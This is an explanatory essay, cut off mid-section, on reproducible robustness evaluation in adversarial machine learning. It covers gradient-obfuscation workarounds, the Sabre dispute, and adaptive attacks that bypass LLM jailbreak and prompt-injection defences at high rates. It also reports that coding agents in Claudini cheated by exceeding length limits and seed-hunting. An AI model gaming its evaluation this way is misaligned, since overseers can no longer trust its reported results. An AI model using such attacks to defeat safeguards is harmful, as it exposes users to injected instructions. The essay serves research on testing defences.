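# Reproducible evaluation and industry-academia cooperation in adversarial machine learning

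## What a robustness claim is and what it means to reproduce one

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on models that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. The research began in the early 2000s and grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues showed, in 2013, that deep neural networks make gross errors on images that differ only slightly from ones they handle well. More than 3,000 papers had been published by the time *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of defended image classifiers.

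Much of that literature makes or disputes robustness claims, which are claims that a given model keeps giving correct answers while someone tries to make it fail. Many of these claims failed when other researchers retested them, though usually nobody had cheated. A robustness claim can be false even if the experiment behind it was honest and repeatable.

### An image classifier and a malware detector

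An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. For example, suppose a classifier sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. An attacker starts with a photograph that it correctly labels "cat" and may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel would affect that error. The attacker then changes the pixels to raise the error, brings any that moved too far back within the limit, and repeats the process. After a few dozen repetitions, the classifier outputs "dog", although a person still sees a cat.

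*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a learned model in the system that scans Gmail attachments for malware. Magika identifies a file's type from 512 bytes each at its beginning, middle and end, and Gmail uses the result to pick a specialised scanner for the file. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and the file could then go to a scanner built for another format.

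The two cases differ in what the attacker may change. With photographs, a human judges the correct label, and "small change" stands in for "change that leaves the content alone". Nobody judges malware by looking at it. Nasr and colleagues point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes that still does its harm is as good a piece of malware as one with ten, so they report byte counts only as a rough gauge of difficulty. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) formally restricts the attacker to a set of alterations after which the program still runs and keeps its malicious behaviour. Most learned detectors work on features, a list of measurements that software extracts from the program. As *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) illustrates, some combinations of features correspond to no program that an attacker could produce by altering a real one.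 An attack that edits the list directly may therefore describe a file that cannot exist.

An attack is a procedure for making a model fail in a way the attacker wants. A defence is a change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to make attacks fail or harder to carry out. Both need a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness may be impossible to disprove by experiment. For the photographs, the threat model might be that the attacker wants the model to give any wrong label, knows everything about the model, and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. For the malware detector, the attacker wants malicious files to pass as harmless and gains little from having harmless files flagged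 as malicious.

A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the whole defended system; many papers call this "white-box". A limited-knowledge attacker knows only part of the system or can only send it queries. Papers call this "grey-box" or "black-box", but they use the terms inconsistently. These differences matter when comparing results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots and similar machines, warns against directly comparing attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal) across different threat models.

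Attacks fall into four main families.

- Evasion alters an input to a finished model so that the output is wrong.
- Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves.
- Model stealing uses a model's answers to build a copy of it.
- Membership inference works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

Evasion has had the most attention. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that 52% of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 considered it. Two closely related attacks have since emerged with language models: the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will process.

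### Robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it from above

The usual measure of robustness for a classifier is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still labels correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x_i)}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

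Here $\Delta(x_i)$ is the set of allowed changes to $x_i$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum takes the worst case, so an input scores 0 if any allowed change makes the classifier wrong. The formula then averages these scores over the inputs. Since making no change is always allowed, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and in practice it is often far lower. An early leader of the RobustBench ranking labelled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and at most 66.56% under attack.

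Robustness claims need worst-case testing, even though random noise would be much easier to test, because an attacker deliberately searches for failures that random testing is likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

The minimum is hard to compute because there are too many candidate images to check one by one. A 32-by-32 colour image holds 3,072 numbers. If each can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, one photograph has roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidate images. Croce and colleagues also note that, with the usual limits on the size of the change, the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

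So researchers run an attack, which returns one candidate change $\delta_A(x_i)$ for each input, and count how many inputs the classifier still gets right. That candidate is one member of the allowed set, and the minimum over a set is never larger than the value at one of its members:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_A(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x_i)}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

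Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on images where this one fails. Adding a second attack, and counting an image as broken if either attack breaks it, can lower the bound but never raise it.

A bound from the other side requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the model's answer on a given input. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, though often one so far below the truth that Croce and colleagues left them out of their ranking. (Some papers reverse the vocabulary. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, measure the worst-case change in a model's output, a quantity that grows as robustness shrinks, so that attacks supply the lower bound and certificates the upper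 one.)

A published robust accuracy therefore depends on both the strength of the defence and the weakness of the attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, because its results don't show whether a high score comes from a strong defence or a weak attack. They also object to testing at a single size of change. When they varied the size on the ten-class photographs, measuring changes by Euclidean distance, 17 defences moved by five or more places in the ranking.

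### A result that reproduces and is still false

In a hypothetical example, a team publishes a defended image classifier and tests it on 1,000 images with a fixed attack, which predates the defence and runs with its standard settings. The classifier still labels 600 images correctly, so the team reports a robust accuracy of 60%.

A second team studies how the defence works and builds an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence, within the same threat model. The adaptive attack breaks 550 of the 600 images that survived the fixed attack. The remaining 50 give a measured robust accuracy of 5%, so by the inequality above, true robust accuracy is at most 5%.

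*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates, on a published model, one way a competent attack could miss 550 images. If a classifier's internal scores are very large, its gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds almost all of it to zero, and an attack that relies on the gradient fails. Dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the classifier's decisions, so the attack can then find adversarial examples that already existed.

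A third team downloads the first team's code, runs it and gets 60% again. The first team's result involved no bug, lucky random seed or invented data. Rerunning the code confirms that this attack left 60% of the images correctly labelled, but it doesn't test the claim that the classifier has a robust accuracy of 60%, which is false.

It helps to distinguish reproduction, replication and re-evaluation. Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data and getting the reported result. Replication means getting that result with an independent implementation or new data. Re-evaluation means testing the published defence with a different or stronger attack.

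| Activity | What stays the same | What changes | Outcome in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Code, data and attack | The people running them | 60% |
| Replication | The defence and attack as the paper describes them | The implementation or the data | About 60% |
| Re-evaluation | The defence and its threat model | The attack | 5% |

The middle row is perhaps the most surprising, because independent replication is strong evidence in most sciences. In adversarial machine learning, a team could rebuild the defence from scratch, apply the same fixed attack and miss the same weakness. Re-evaluation does not require an adaptive attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which is not adaptive, on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two.

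The wider machine learning literature recognises that a repeatable result can still be wrong. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) warns that running the same code on the same data can reproduce the same mistake. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on reproducibility into eight topics and also found results that others could reproduce but that meant little because the experimental set-up was flawed. None of the eight topics is the search for a worst case, so adversarial machine learning needs a third term for it.

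In 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). A "replicated" badge on an older paper therefore corresponds to a "reproduced" badge on a newer one. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) also uses "robust" in a sense unrelated to attackers, to describe a result that survives a different analysis of the same data.

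### Models, systems and the people who study them

All of this concerns a model by itself, but a company runs an ML system, a product in which the learned model is one component among filters, rules and human review. Gmail first checks a file against known malware signatures, then routes it using Magika and other components, then sends it to a specialised scanner. The attack on Magika did not need to defeat the scanner designed for the malicious file, because it could prevent the file from being routed there. Conversely, fooling Magika does not help an attacker if the signature check has already caught the file. Magika's robust accuracy, however well measured, is therefore not the probability that Gmail stops a piece of malware.

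The same gap exists for images. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that prepares a picture for the model, which causes that step to produce a different picture. The model labels the new picture correctly, but the system as a whole is wrong.

How much of this outsiders can check depends on whether the system is open or closed. An open system's code is public. Outsiders cannot inspect the code or components of a closed system, although they may be able to use the product, sometimes for a fee or under a query limit. A company can also change a closed model between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce. Real products can be partly open and partly closed. Gmail was using Magika with the parameters Google had published when Nasr and colleagues attacked it, but other parts of the pipeline were private. An outsider could therefore have perfect knowledge of the model but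 limited knowledge of the system, so "white-box" describes the situation poorly.

Four kinds of organisation work on the subject, and they often co-author papers. University groups publish many of the attacks and defences; RobustBench came out of Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton. Company research teams do similar work with more access to products. Security product teams build and run the detectors, and Gmail's engineers helped test the attack on Magika. Government institutes mostly supply shared terms and guidance, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). People also move between employers. By the time the Gmail study appeared, two of its Google DeepMind authors were at OpenAI and Anthropic.

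These groups disagree about what would make the research more reliable and useful, and four views recur. Carlini and colleagues want every defence to face attacks designed specifically to break it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommended earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to study deployed systems, including their costs, together with the people who run them. Schwinn and colleagues want academic work on language models to concentrate on open models and smaller problems where success can be measured. Others hold that ordinary safeguards around a model, such as limits on access or human review, are often enough without making the model itself more robust.

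Views differ on four questions: whether releasing code makes a result trustworthy, which attackers a defence should face in testing, whether cooperation with companies improves the defences those companies deploy, and whether researchers who depend on a company for access can stay independent of it.

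## The case for testing defences with attacks designed against them

Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye, Florian Tramèr and various co-authors argue that evaluating a defence requires a serious attempt to break it. If a team tests its new defence against ten known attacks and all ten fail, the team has learned only that the defence stops those ten.

One working attack refutes a robustness claim, whereas the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works. Known attacks are a poor sample of the possible ones, because they predate the defence and its designers usually had them in mind. A real attacker reads the paper and chooses an attack to suit the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner therefore liken a final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers hold back when they train a model. The designers have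 to specify the defence completely before this attack, and if they change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack.

All this assumes a well-informed attacker, and how realistic that assumption is remains a separate dispute. For image classifiers, there is a specific reason why ordinary testing misses a lot.

### How a defence can hide its own weakness

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. A defence can spoil the gradient without removing any adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect obfuscated gradients and found three causes. Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Some behave randomly, so the attacker gets a different gradient every time. Others pass the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

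A one-pixel example shows the effect of rounding. The defence $g$ rounds the pixel's brightness $x$, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, to one decimal before the classifier receives it. The classifier outputs "dog" if $g(x)$ exceeds 0.55 and "cat" otherwise. The pixel starts at 0.52 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.05, so $x$ can range from 0.47 to 0.57.

At 0.52 the rounded value is 0.5 and the output is "cat". The attacker wants to raise the score $s(x)=g(x)-0.55$ above zero, so the attack computes

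$$\frac{ds}{dx}=\frac{ds}{dg}\cdot\frac{dg}{dx}=1\times 0=0.$$

The second factor is zero because a tiny change to 0.52 leaves the rounded value at 0.5. This makes the gradient zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. The value stays at 0.52 however many times the attack repeats the step, and the evaluation records the input as robust.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can do better. Rounding to one decimal never shifts a value by more than 0.05, so $g(x)$ is roughly $x$, and the derivative of $x$ is 1. The attacker keeps the real rounding when computing the classifier's output but substitutes 1 for $dg/dx$ when computing the gradient. The gradient is then 1, so the attack increases the pixel to its limit of 0.57. The real defence rounds that to 0.6, which exceeds 0.55, and the output flips to "dog".

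The adversarial example existed, but the original gradient attack missed it. A fifth of the allowed range, from 0.55 to 0.57, rounds to 0.6, so a few random guesses would probably have done better.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. For a classifier $f$ behind a preprocessing step $g$ that changes its input only slightly, they approximate the gradient at a point $\hat{x}$ as

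$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}.$$

If the identity function is too poor an approximation, the attacker picks another smooth function that resembles the troublesome step. The attacker must use this function only to compute the gradient. When the three researchers also used it to compute the output, the attack became far weaker or failed, because it was then aimed at a different model. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations.

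Randomness calls for a different remedy. Suppose a defence resizes and shifts every image at random before classifying it. A change that fools the classifier at one size may do nothing at another, and a gradient from one random draw suits only that draw. The attacker can instead aim for changes that work on average over the random transformations $t$. Since the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients,

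$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

At each step, the attacker draws $k$ random transformations, computes a gradient for each and uses the average to adjust the image. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it with only a single step along a single random gradient. Another team, whose defence randomly resized and padded images, had considered an attack over many more random patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Averaging gradients reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

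An attacker can get around the third cause, long chains of computation, by searching over a different variable that produces images the chain leaves unchanged. The attacker then doesn't need to differentiate through the chain.

The three researchers tried these methods on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against a perfect-knowledge attacker, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. When these seven were tested without the extra training that some of the papers added, the attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the other. The attacks stayed within each paper's threat model, which matters because breaking a defence by exceeding its limits is easy and does not refute the paper's claim.

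One of the two exceptions was adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples that an attack keeps generating during training; it kept 47%. The other was a variant that kept 15%. Its designers had run a strong attack on it themselves and claimed only 16%. So the claims that held up came from teams that had already attacked their own models hard, and they were much more modest than the claims that failed.

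A false claim can also lead designers to make a model worse. One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros that show which thresholds it passes. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. But they had trained the model only against their own weak attack, and the new attack cut accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

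### Sanity checks and standard attack suites

Adversarial examples made for a different model lowered the accuracy of the thermometer encoding defence to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defence left it at 80%. More access should never make an attacker less successful, so these results showed that the full-access attack was not working properly, even before anyone had broken the defence.

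Carlini, Athalye and others collected such signs into the 2019 guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Several of the checks need no knowledge of how the defence works:

- An attack that takes many small steps should succeed at least as often as one that takes a single step.
- Attacks that ignore gradients, including plain random noise, should not outperform attacks that use them.
- Success should rise as the allowed change grows. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier should then do better than guessing.

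The guidelines also recommend adaptive attacks, which should outperform all others, and tests that remove a defence's components one at a time to show which ones contribute to its robustness. According to the guidelines, running many nearly identical attacks adds little. A failed check shows that something is wrong with the evaluation, but passing every check doesn't show that the defence works, because a competent attack can still miss the weakness.

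The following year Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One of them, ME-Net, had been public for less than a year. The researchers also advised attackers to rely more on a defence's code than on the imperfect description in its paper.

Designing thirteen attacks by hand takes a great deal of expert labour. In 2020, Croce and Hein instead introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that runs on any classifier that supplies the outputs it needs. AutoAttack adjusts its own step size, which catches evaluations that used too few steps or poor settings, and one of its attacks uses no gradients, which catches some gradient obfuscation. RobustBench then adopted the suite so that a new defence would face at least the same attacks as its predecessors.

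The 2018 results imply that a fixed suite of attacks will miss some weaknesses, because it contains no smooth substitute for a particular defence's rounding step and no way to handle a particular source of randomness. RobustBench therefore restricted its ranking to classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time, which excludes largely the same designs that produce obfuscated gradients. The ranking is useful for classifiers that meet these restrictions, but a good AutoAttack score is little evidence of robustness for those that don't. Croce and Hein themselves described their suite and adaptive attacks as complementary.

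### Sabre

Five years after the guidelines, reviewers could still easily miss the signs, as they did with a defence called Sabre. Sabre filters an image to remove adversarial changes, then passes the result to a classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top security conferences, accepted the paper for 2024. The paper reported that, at the usual limit of 8/255, the best attacks on small colour photographs succeeded only 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

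Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the Sabre paper's other results could not have come from a correct evaluation. Sabre appeared to keep about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5. On speech recordings, accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% with one. Carlini found these two anomalies by giving GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images of the paper, asking what looked concerning, and then checking the answers.

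The fault was one line of code in Sabre's evaluation. It wrapped the filter in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which replaced the filter's good gradient with a much poorer estimate. When Carlini removed the wrapper, robust accuracy fell to 0% on the photographs and below 5% on handwritten digits. Accuracy on the digits also fell to 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100.

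Sabre's designers accepted that the attack worked and released altered code, and the exchange repeated itself.

| Release | What was wrong with the gradient | Carlini's change | Accuracy on photographs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A needless wrapper replaced it with a poor estimate | Removed the wrapper | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step made it point away from adversarial examples | Added a wrapper | 0%, on a model Carlini trained himself |
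| Third | Rounding to eight levels made it zero | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Following it raised accuracy to 100%, for reasons Carlini did not establish | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

The same wrapper caused the problem in the first release but was the solution in the second. No fixed rule about when to use it would have worked for both, so someone had to examine what the code did to see which case applied. The original evaluation was flawed even though it included AutoAttack, the standard suite.

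In responding to the critique, Sabre's designers relied partly on their reading of "adaptive attack", which they had taken to mean choosing, for each input, whichever of several existing attacks works best. They considered an attack designed specifically against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope and left it for future work. They explained the odd accuracies by saying that the filter also removes noise from ordinary inputs. Their threat model excluded attacks that ignore gradients.

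Carlini replied that "adaptive attack" has a standard meaning, an attack fitted to the details of a defence to refute its claims, and that the Sabre paper didn't give a different one. On the threat model, he argued that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them. He seems right on both points, though the misreading is understandable because the 2018 paper, right after defining adaptive attacks, recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. That is sound advice for combining attacks, but it doesn't make any of them adaptive.

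This account comes from Carlini, who was a party to the dispute. The designers' published response addresses his criticisms of the original evaluation but not his account of the later releases. However, the code changes are short and public, so others can check the central claim without trusting either side.

### Language models and human attackers

When research on attacks and defences moved to language models, much of it stopped using adaptive testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection were usually tested using either a fixed list of old attack texts or a generic search with little computing power. They considered this worse than how image classifier defences were tested a decade earlier.

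"The Attacker Moves Second" re-evaluated twelve defences, using against each the attack judged most likely to work. The automated attacks all repeat the same steps: propose candidate texts, score the model's reactions, and use the most promising candidates to produce the next batch. One version uses gradients, another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and a third has a language model modify the most successful texts. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in an online competition.

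| Approach | Defences | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success above 95% against all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
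| A secret test that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

Earlier tests with fixed attacks had found much lower success rates, as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Meta-SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a test environment in which a model uses tools such as email. The adaptive search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time in the same environment.

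Attacks on MELON give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again, since those actions must then come from the untrusted material. Attackers using an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing the design. With full knowledge of it, they succeeded 95% of the time, after finding a way to make the injected instructions depend on which request the model was handling. Most of their success therefore came from persistent searching.

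Human attackers mattered more here than they had for images. A simple program finds the right pixel changes far better than a person can, but people are good at inventing pretexts. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure counts a success if any one of hundreds of people managed it, so it doesn't show that a typical participant outperformed the search. But the search missed attacks that people could find, so surviving an automated attack is weak evidence that a defence would survive a crowd of human attackers.

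Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by these numbers, because they kept each paper's own test set-up. They also gave the attacker generous computing power, reasoning that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. This is a reasonable test of whether a defence is sound in principle. A company may still value a defence that stops casual attackers, and the team accepts that filters have some use for this.

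Since then, commercial models have become harder to attack within a limited number of tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate against Sol for a single attempt was 3.1%, so a success rate means very little without the number of attempts.

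The success rate for a large attack budget can't be calculated from the rate for a small one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for an earlier Anthropic model. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate for a hundred would be about 99%. The actual rate is much lower, presumably because attacks almost never work on some test cases and work quickly on others. Even a hundred attempts is a small budget by research standards. One widely used gradient attack makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to find one short string.

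Researchers have adopted adaptive testing unevenly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that it was still limited for models that browse the web. The designers of one defence for these models had hardened it only against adaptive text attacks. The designers of a second had tried one fixed instruction aimed at their safeguard, and the designers of a third had not considered tailored attacks.

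### Handing the attack to a model

If expert labour is the bottleneck, language models might supply it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) provides a first measure of whether they can. The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defended image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 from a self-study course whose organisers rewrote known defences to be easy to analyse. A model receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the allowed limit. Scoring requires no judgement because the benchmark runs the defended classifier on the returned images.

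In an early version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) split the work into four tasks that follow the steps of a human attacker. The model gets the defence to run on an image, makes it differentiable, tries a single step along the gradient, and then extends this to an attack of many steps. They counted a defence as broken if the attack cut its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, completed the first task on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. Most of its failures therefore came in the first two tasks, before any attack had started. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Failures at the last stage were typically due to obfuscated gradients,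 for which the model never found the remedy.

The version published in July 2025 has higher scores. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, even though the two scored almost the same on the exercises (79% and 75%). Scores on tidy exercises are therefore a poor guide to performance on messy research code. Newer models have long overtaken the ones tested, so 37% is best read as a lower bound on what current models can break.

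Later work gave models a larger role. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents write new attack algorithms for language models. An agent starts with more than 30 published methods and their results, then repeatedly proposes a variant, runs it within a fixed computing budget and studies the score, without human involvement. Against a safety filter that OpenAI had released openly, the best resulting algorithm succeeded on 80% of held-out test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The agents also developed algorithms on unrelated models, and the best of these reached 100% success against the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after automated tuning.

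The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. All the attacks needed full access to the target model's parameters, so they would not run directly against a closed product. Neither limitation matters much for evaluating a defence whose designers have the parameters. *Claudini* proposes that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the minimum for a credible robustness claim, which seems reasonable as long as survival is not treated as sufficient evidence of robustness.

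### When the result depends on who attacks

The quality of an adaptive evaluation depends on the evaluator's skill, which is a problem for reproducibility. Two competent teams may attack the same defence and report very different numbers, whereas a fixed suite of attacks at least gives everyone the same result.

Meta-SecAlign illustrates the problem. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. *CoDeL* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, measured 18.9% using AutoDojo, an automated suite that adapts its attacks to the defence under test. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but a reader who saw only the 18.9% figure would think Meta-SecAlign a fairly good defence. Both of the higher figures come from attacks that could fairly be called adaptive, so calling an attack adaptive guarantees little about its strength.

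Trying to break one's own defence is not always enough either. One of the ICLR papers that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner refuted had tested its defence with an adaptive attack, which failed. Data Sentinel's designers likewise reported that it stopped almost every attack, including those they had adapted to it by hand.

The objection is strong against claims that a defence survived, and much weaker against claims that it broke. Finding an attack may take rare skill, but checking one usually doesn't. An attacker who produces 1,000 altered images can hand them over, and anyone with the classifier can count the errors. Carlini offered Sabre's designers exactly such a set for the fourth release, though by his account they would not test it. Since every valid attack gives a true upper bound on robust accuracy, two teams that report 60% and 5% for the same classifier do not contradict each other.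 (With language models checking is harder, because people can disagree about whether an output counts as a success.)

A claim that a defence survived an attack has no comparable check, and recent papers differ over what to do when an adaptive attack achieves little. *CoDeL* reports that AutoDojo succeeded against its defence only 8.1% of the time and presents this as evidence that the defence holds. *APEX* (2026), another defence for language-model agents, tried an attack of the same name, found that it hardly improved on the original attacks with the model under test, and left it out of the reported stress tests because it applied too little pressure. On the view that Carlini and his co-authors defend, *APEX* has the better logic, because the failure of a weak attack is no evidence that a defence is strong, and the proper response is to look for a stronger attack. It would be most useful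 to readers, though, to report the figure along with the doubt about the attack.

Automation can remove some of the dependence on particular people, because others can rerun a program with a stated budget. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* provides public logs of the AutoAdvExBench runs, sorted by defence and model, so readers can see where an attack went wrong. *Claudini* includes a small test of stability, in which two independent runs against the same safety filter produced very different algorithms with similar success rates, 75% and 80%. Two runs are few, however, and the result still depended on the model used, since one of the four agents failed to beat existing methods after ordinary tuning.

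The agents also cheated. After one ran out of real improvements, it lengthened its attack strings beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds. Its score on the training example improved greatly, but its success on held-out requests did not. Automated evaluators therefore need some of the same precautions as the defences they test, including held-out data and a person who reads the logs.

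Designers are often in the best position to find weaknesses in their own defence, as Nasr and colleagues observe, but they also have the most to lose by finding them. Outsiders have little reason to look, because the research community rarely considers breaking a single defence worth publishing. Attack papers therefore tend to cover ten or thirteen defences at a time, and a defence that none of them includes may keep its published number for years. Cheap automated attacks could perhaps help most with this problem. In the early AutoAdvExBench runs, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

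## The case for studying deployed systems together with the people who run them

Adaptive attacks can make a claim about a model's robustness more reliable, but they can't show whether the model resembles the systems companies run. Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson, Savino Dambra, David Freeman, Fabio Pierazzi and Kevin Roundy argue that it usually doesn't, and that researchers need help from the people who operate real systems. When they published their paper in December 2022, two worked at universities and four in industry, at Meta, Norton and the AI security start-up Robust Intelligence.

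Most of the positions in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a July 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long meetings of computer scientists. Five of the six co-authors attended, and Nicholas Carlini was one of the four organisers. Despite the paper's title, Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for research to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, as worst-case testing does. They criticise researchers for rarely considering anything beyond the model.

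They take four positions:

- Threat models must state what the attacker can see and do at every component of the ML system.
- Threat models must include the costs to the attacker and the defender.
- Practitioners and academics must collaborate.
- The field must encourage researchers to release code through a "just culture", in which people treat mistakes as something to learn from.

They write "must" throughout but add that work ignoring these positions can still be valid. The positions on components and on collaboration both rest on the observation that outsiders seldom know what surrounds a deployed model.

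### Facebook's four layers

A typical paper on evading a spam detector assumes that a single classifier reads a post, allows or blocks it, and immediately shows the decision to the user who posted it. An attacker can then submit any number of variants and learn from each decision. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a different system at Facebook, where a spammer who wanted to post a pornographic image with a link, for example, had to get the post through four layers.

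1. The automation layer asks whether a script or bot is performing the action. It blocks rapid, repeated queries, which many limited-knowledge attacks depend on.
2. The access layer asks whether the user obtained permission to post legitimately. It looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen access tokens.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as unusual speed or odd patterns of contact with other people.
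4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech. The deep learning models that research papers usually attack belong here.

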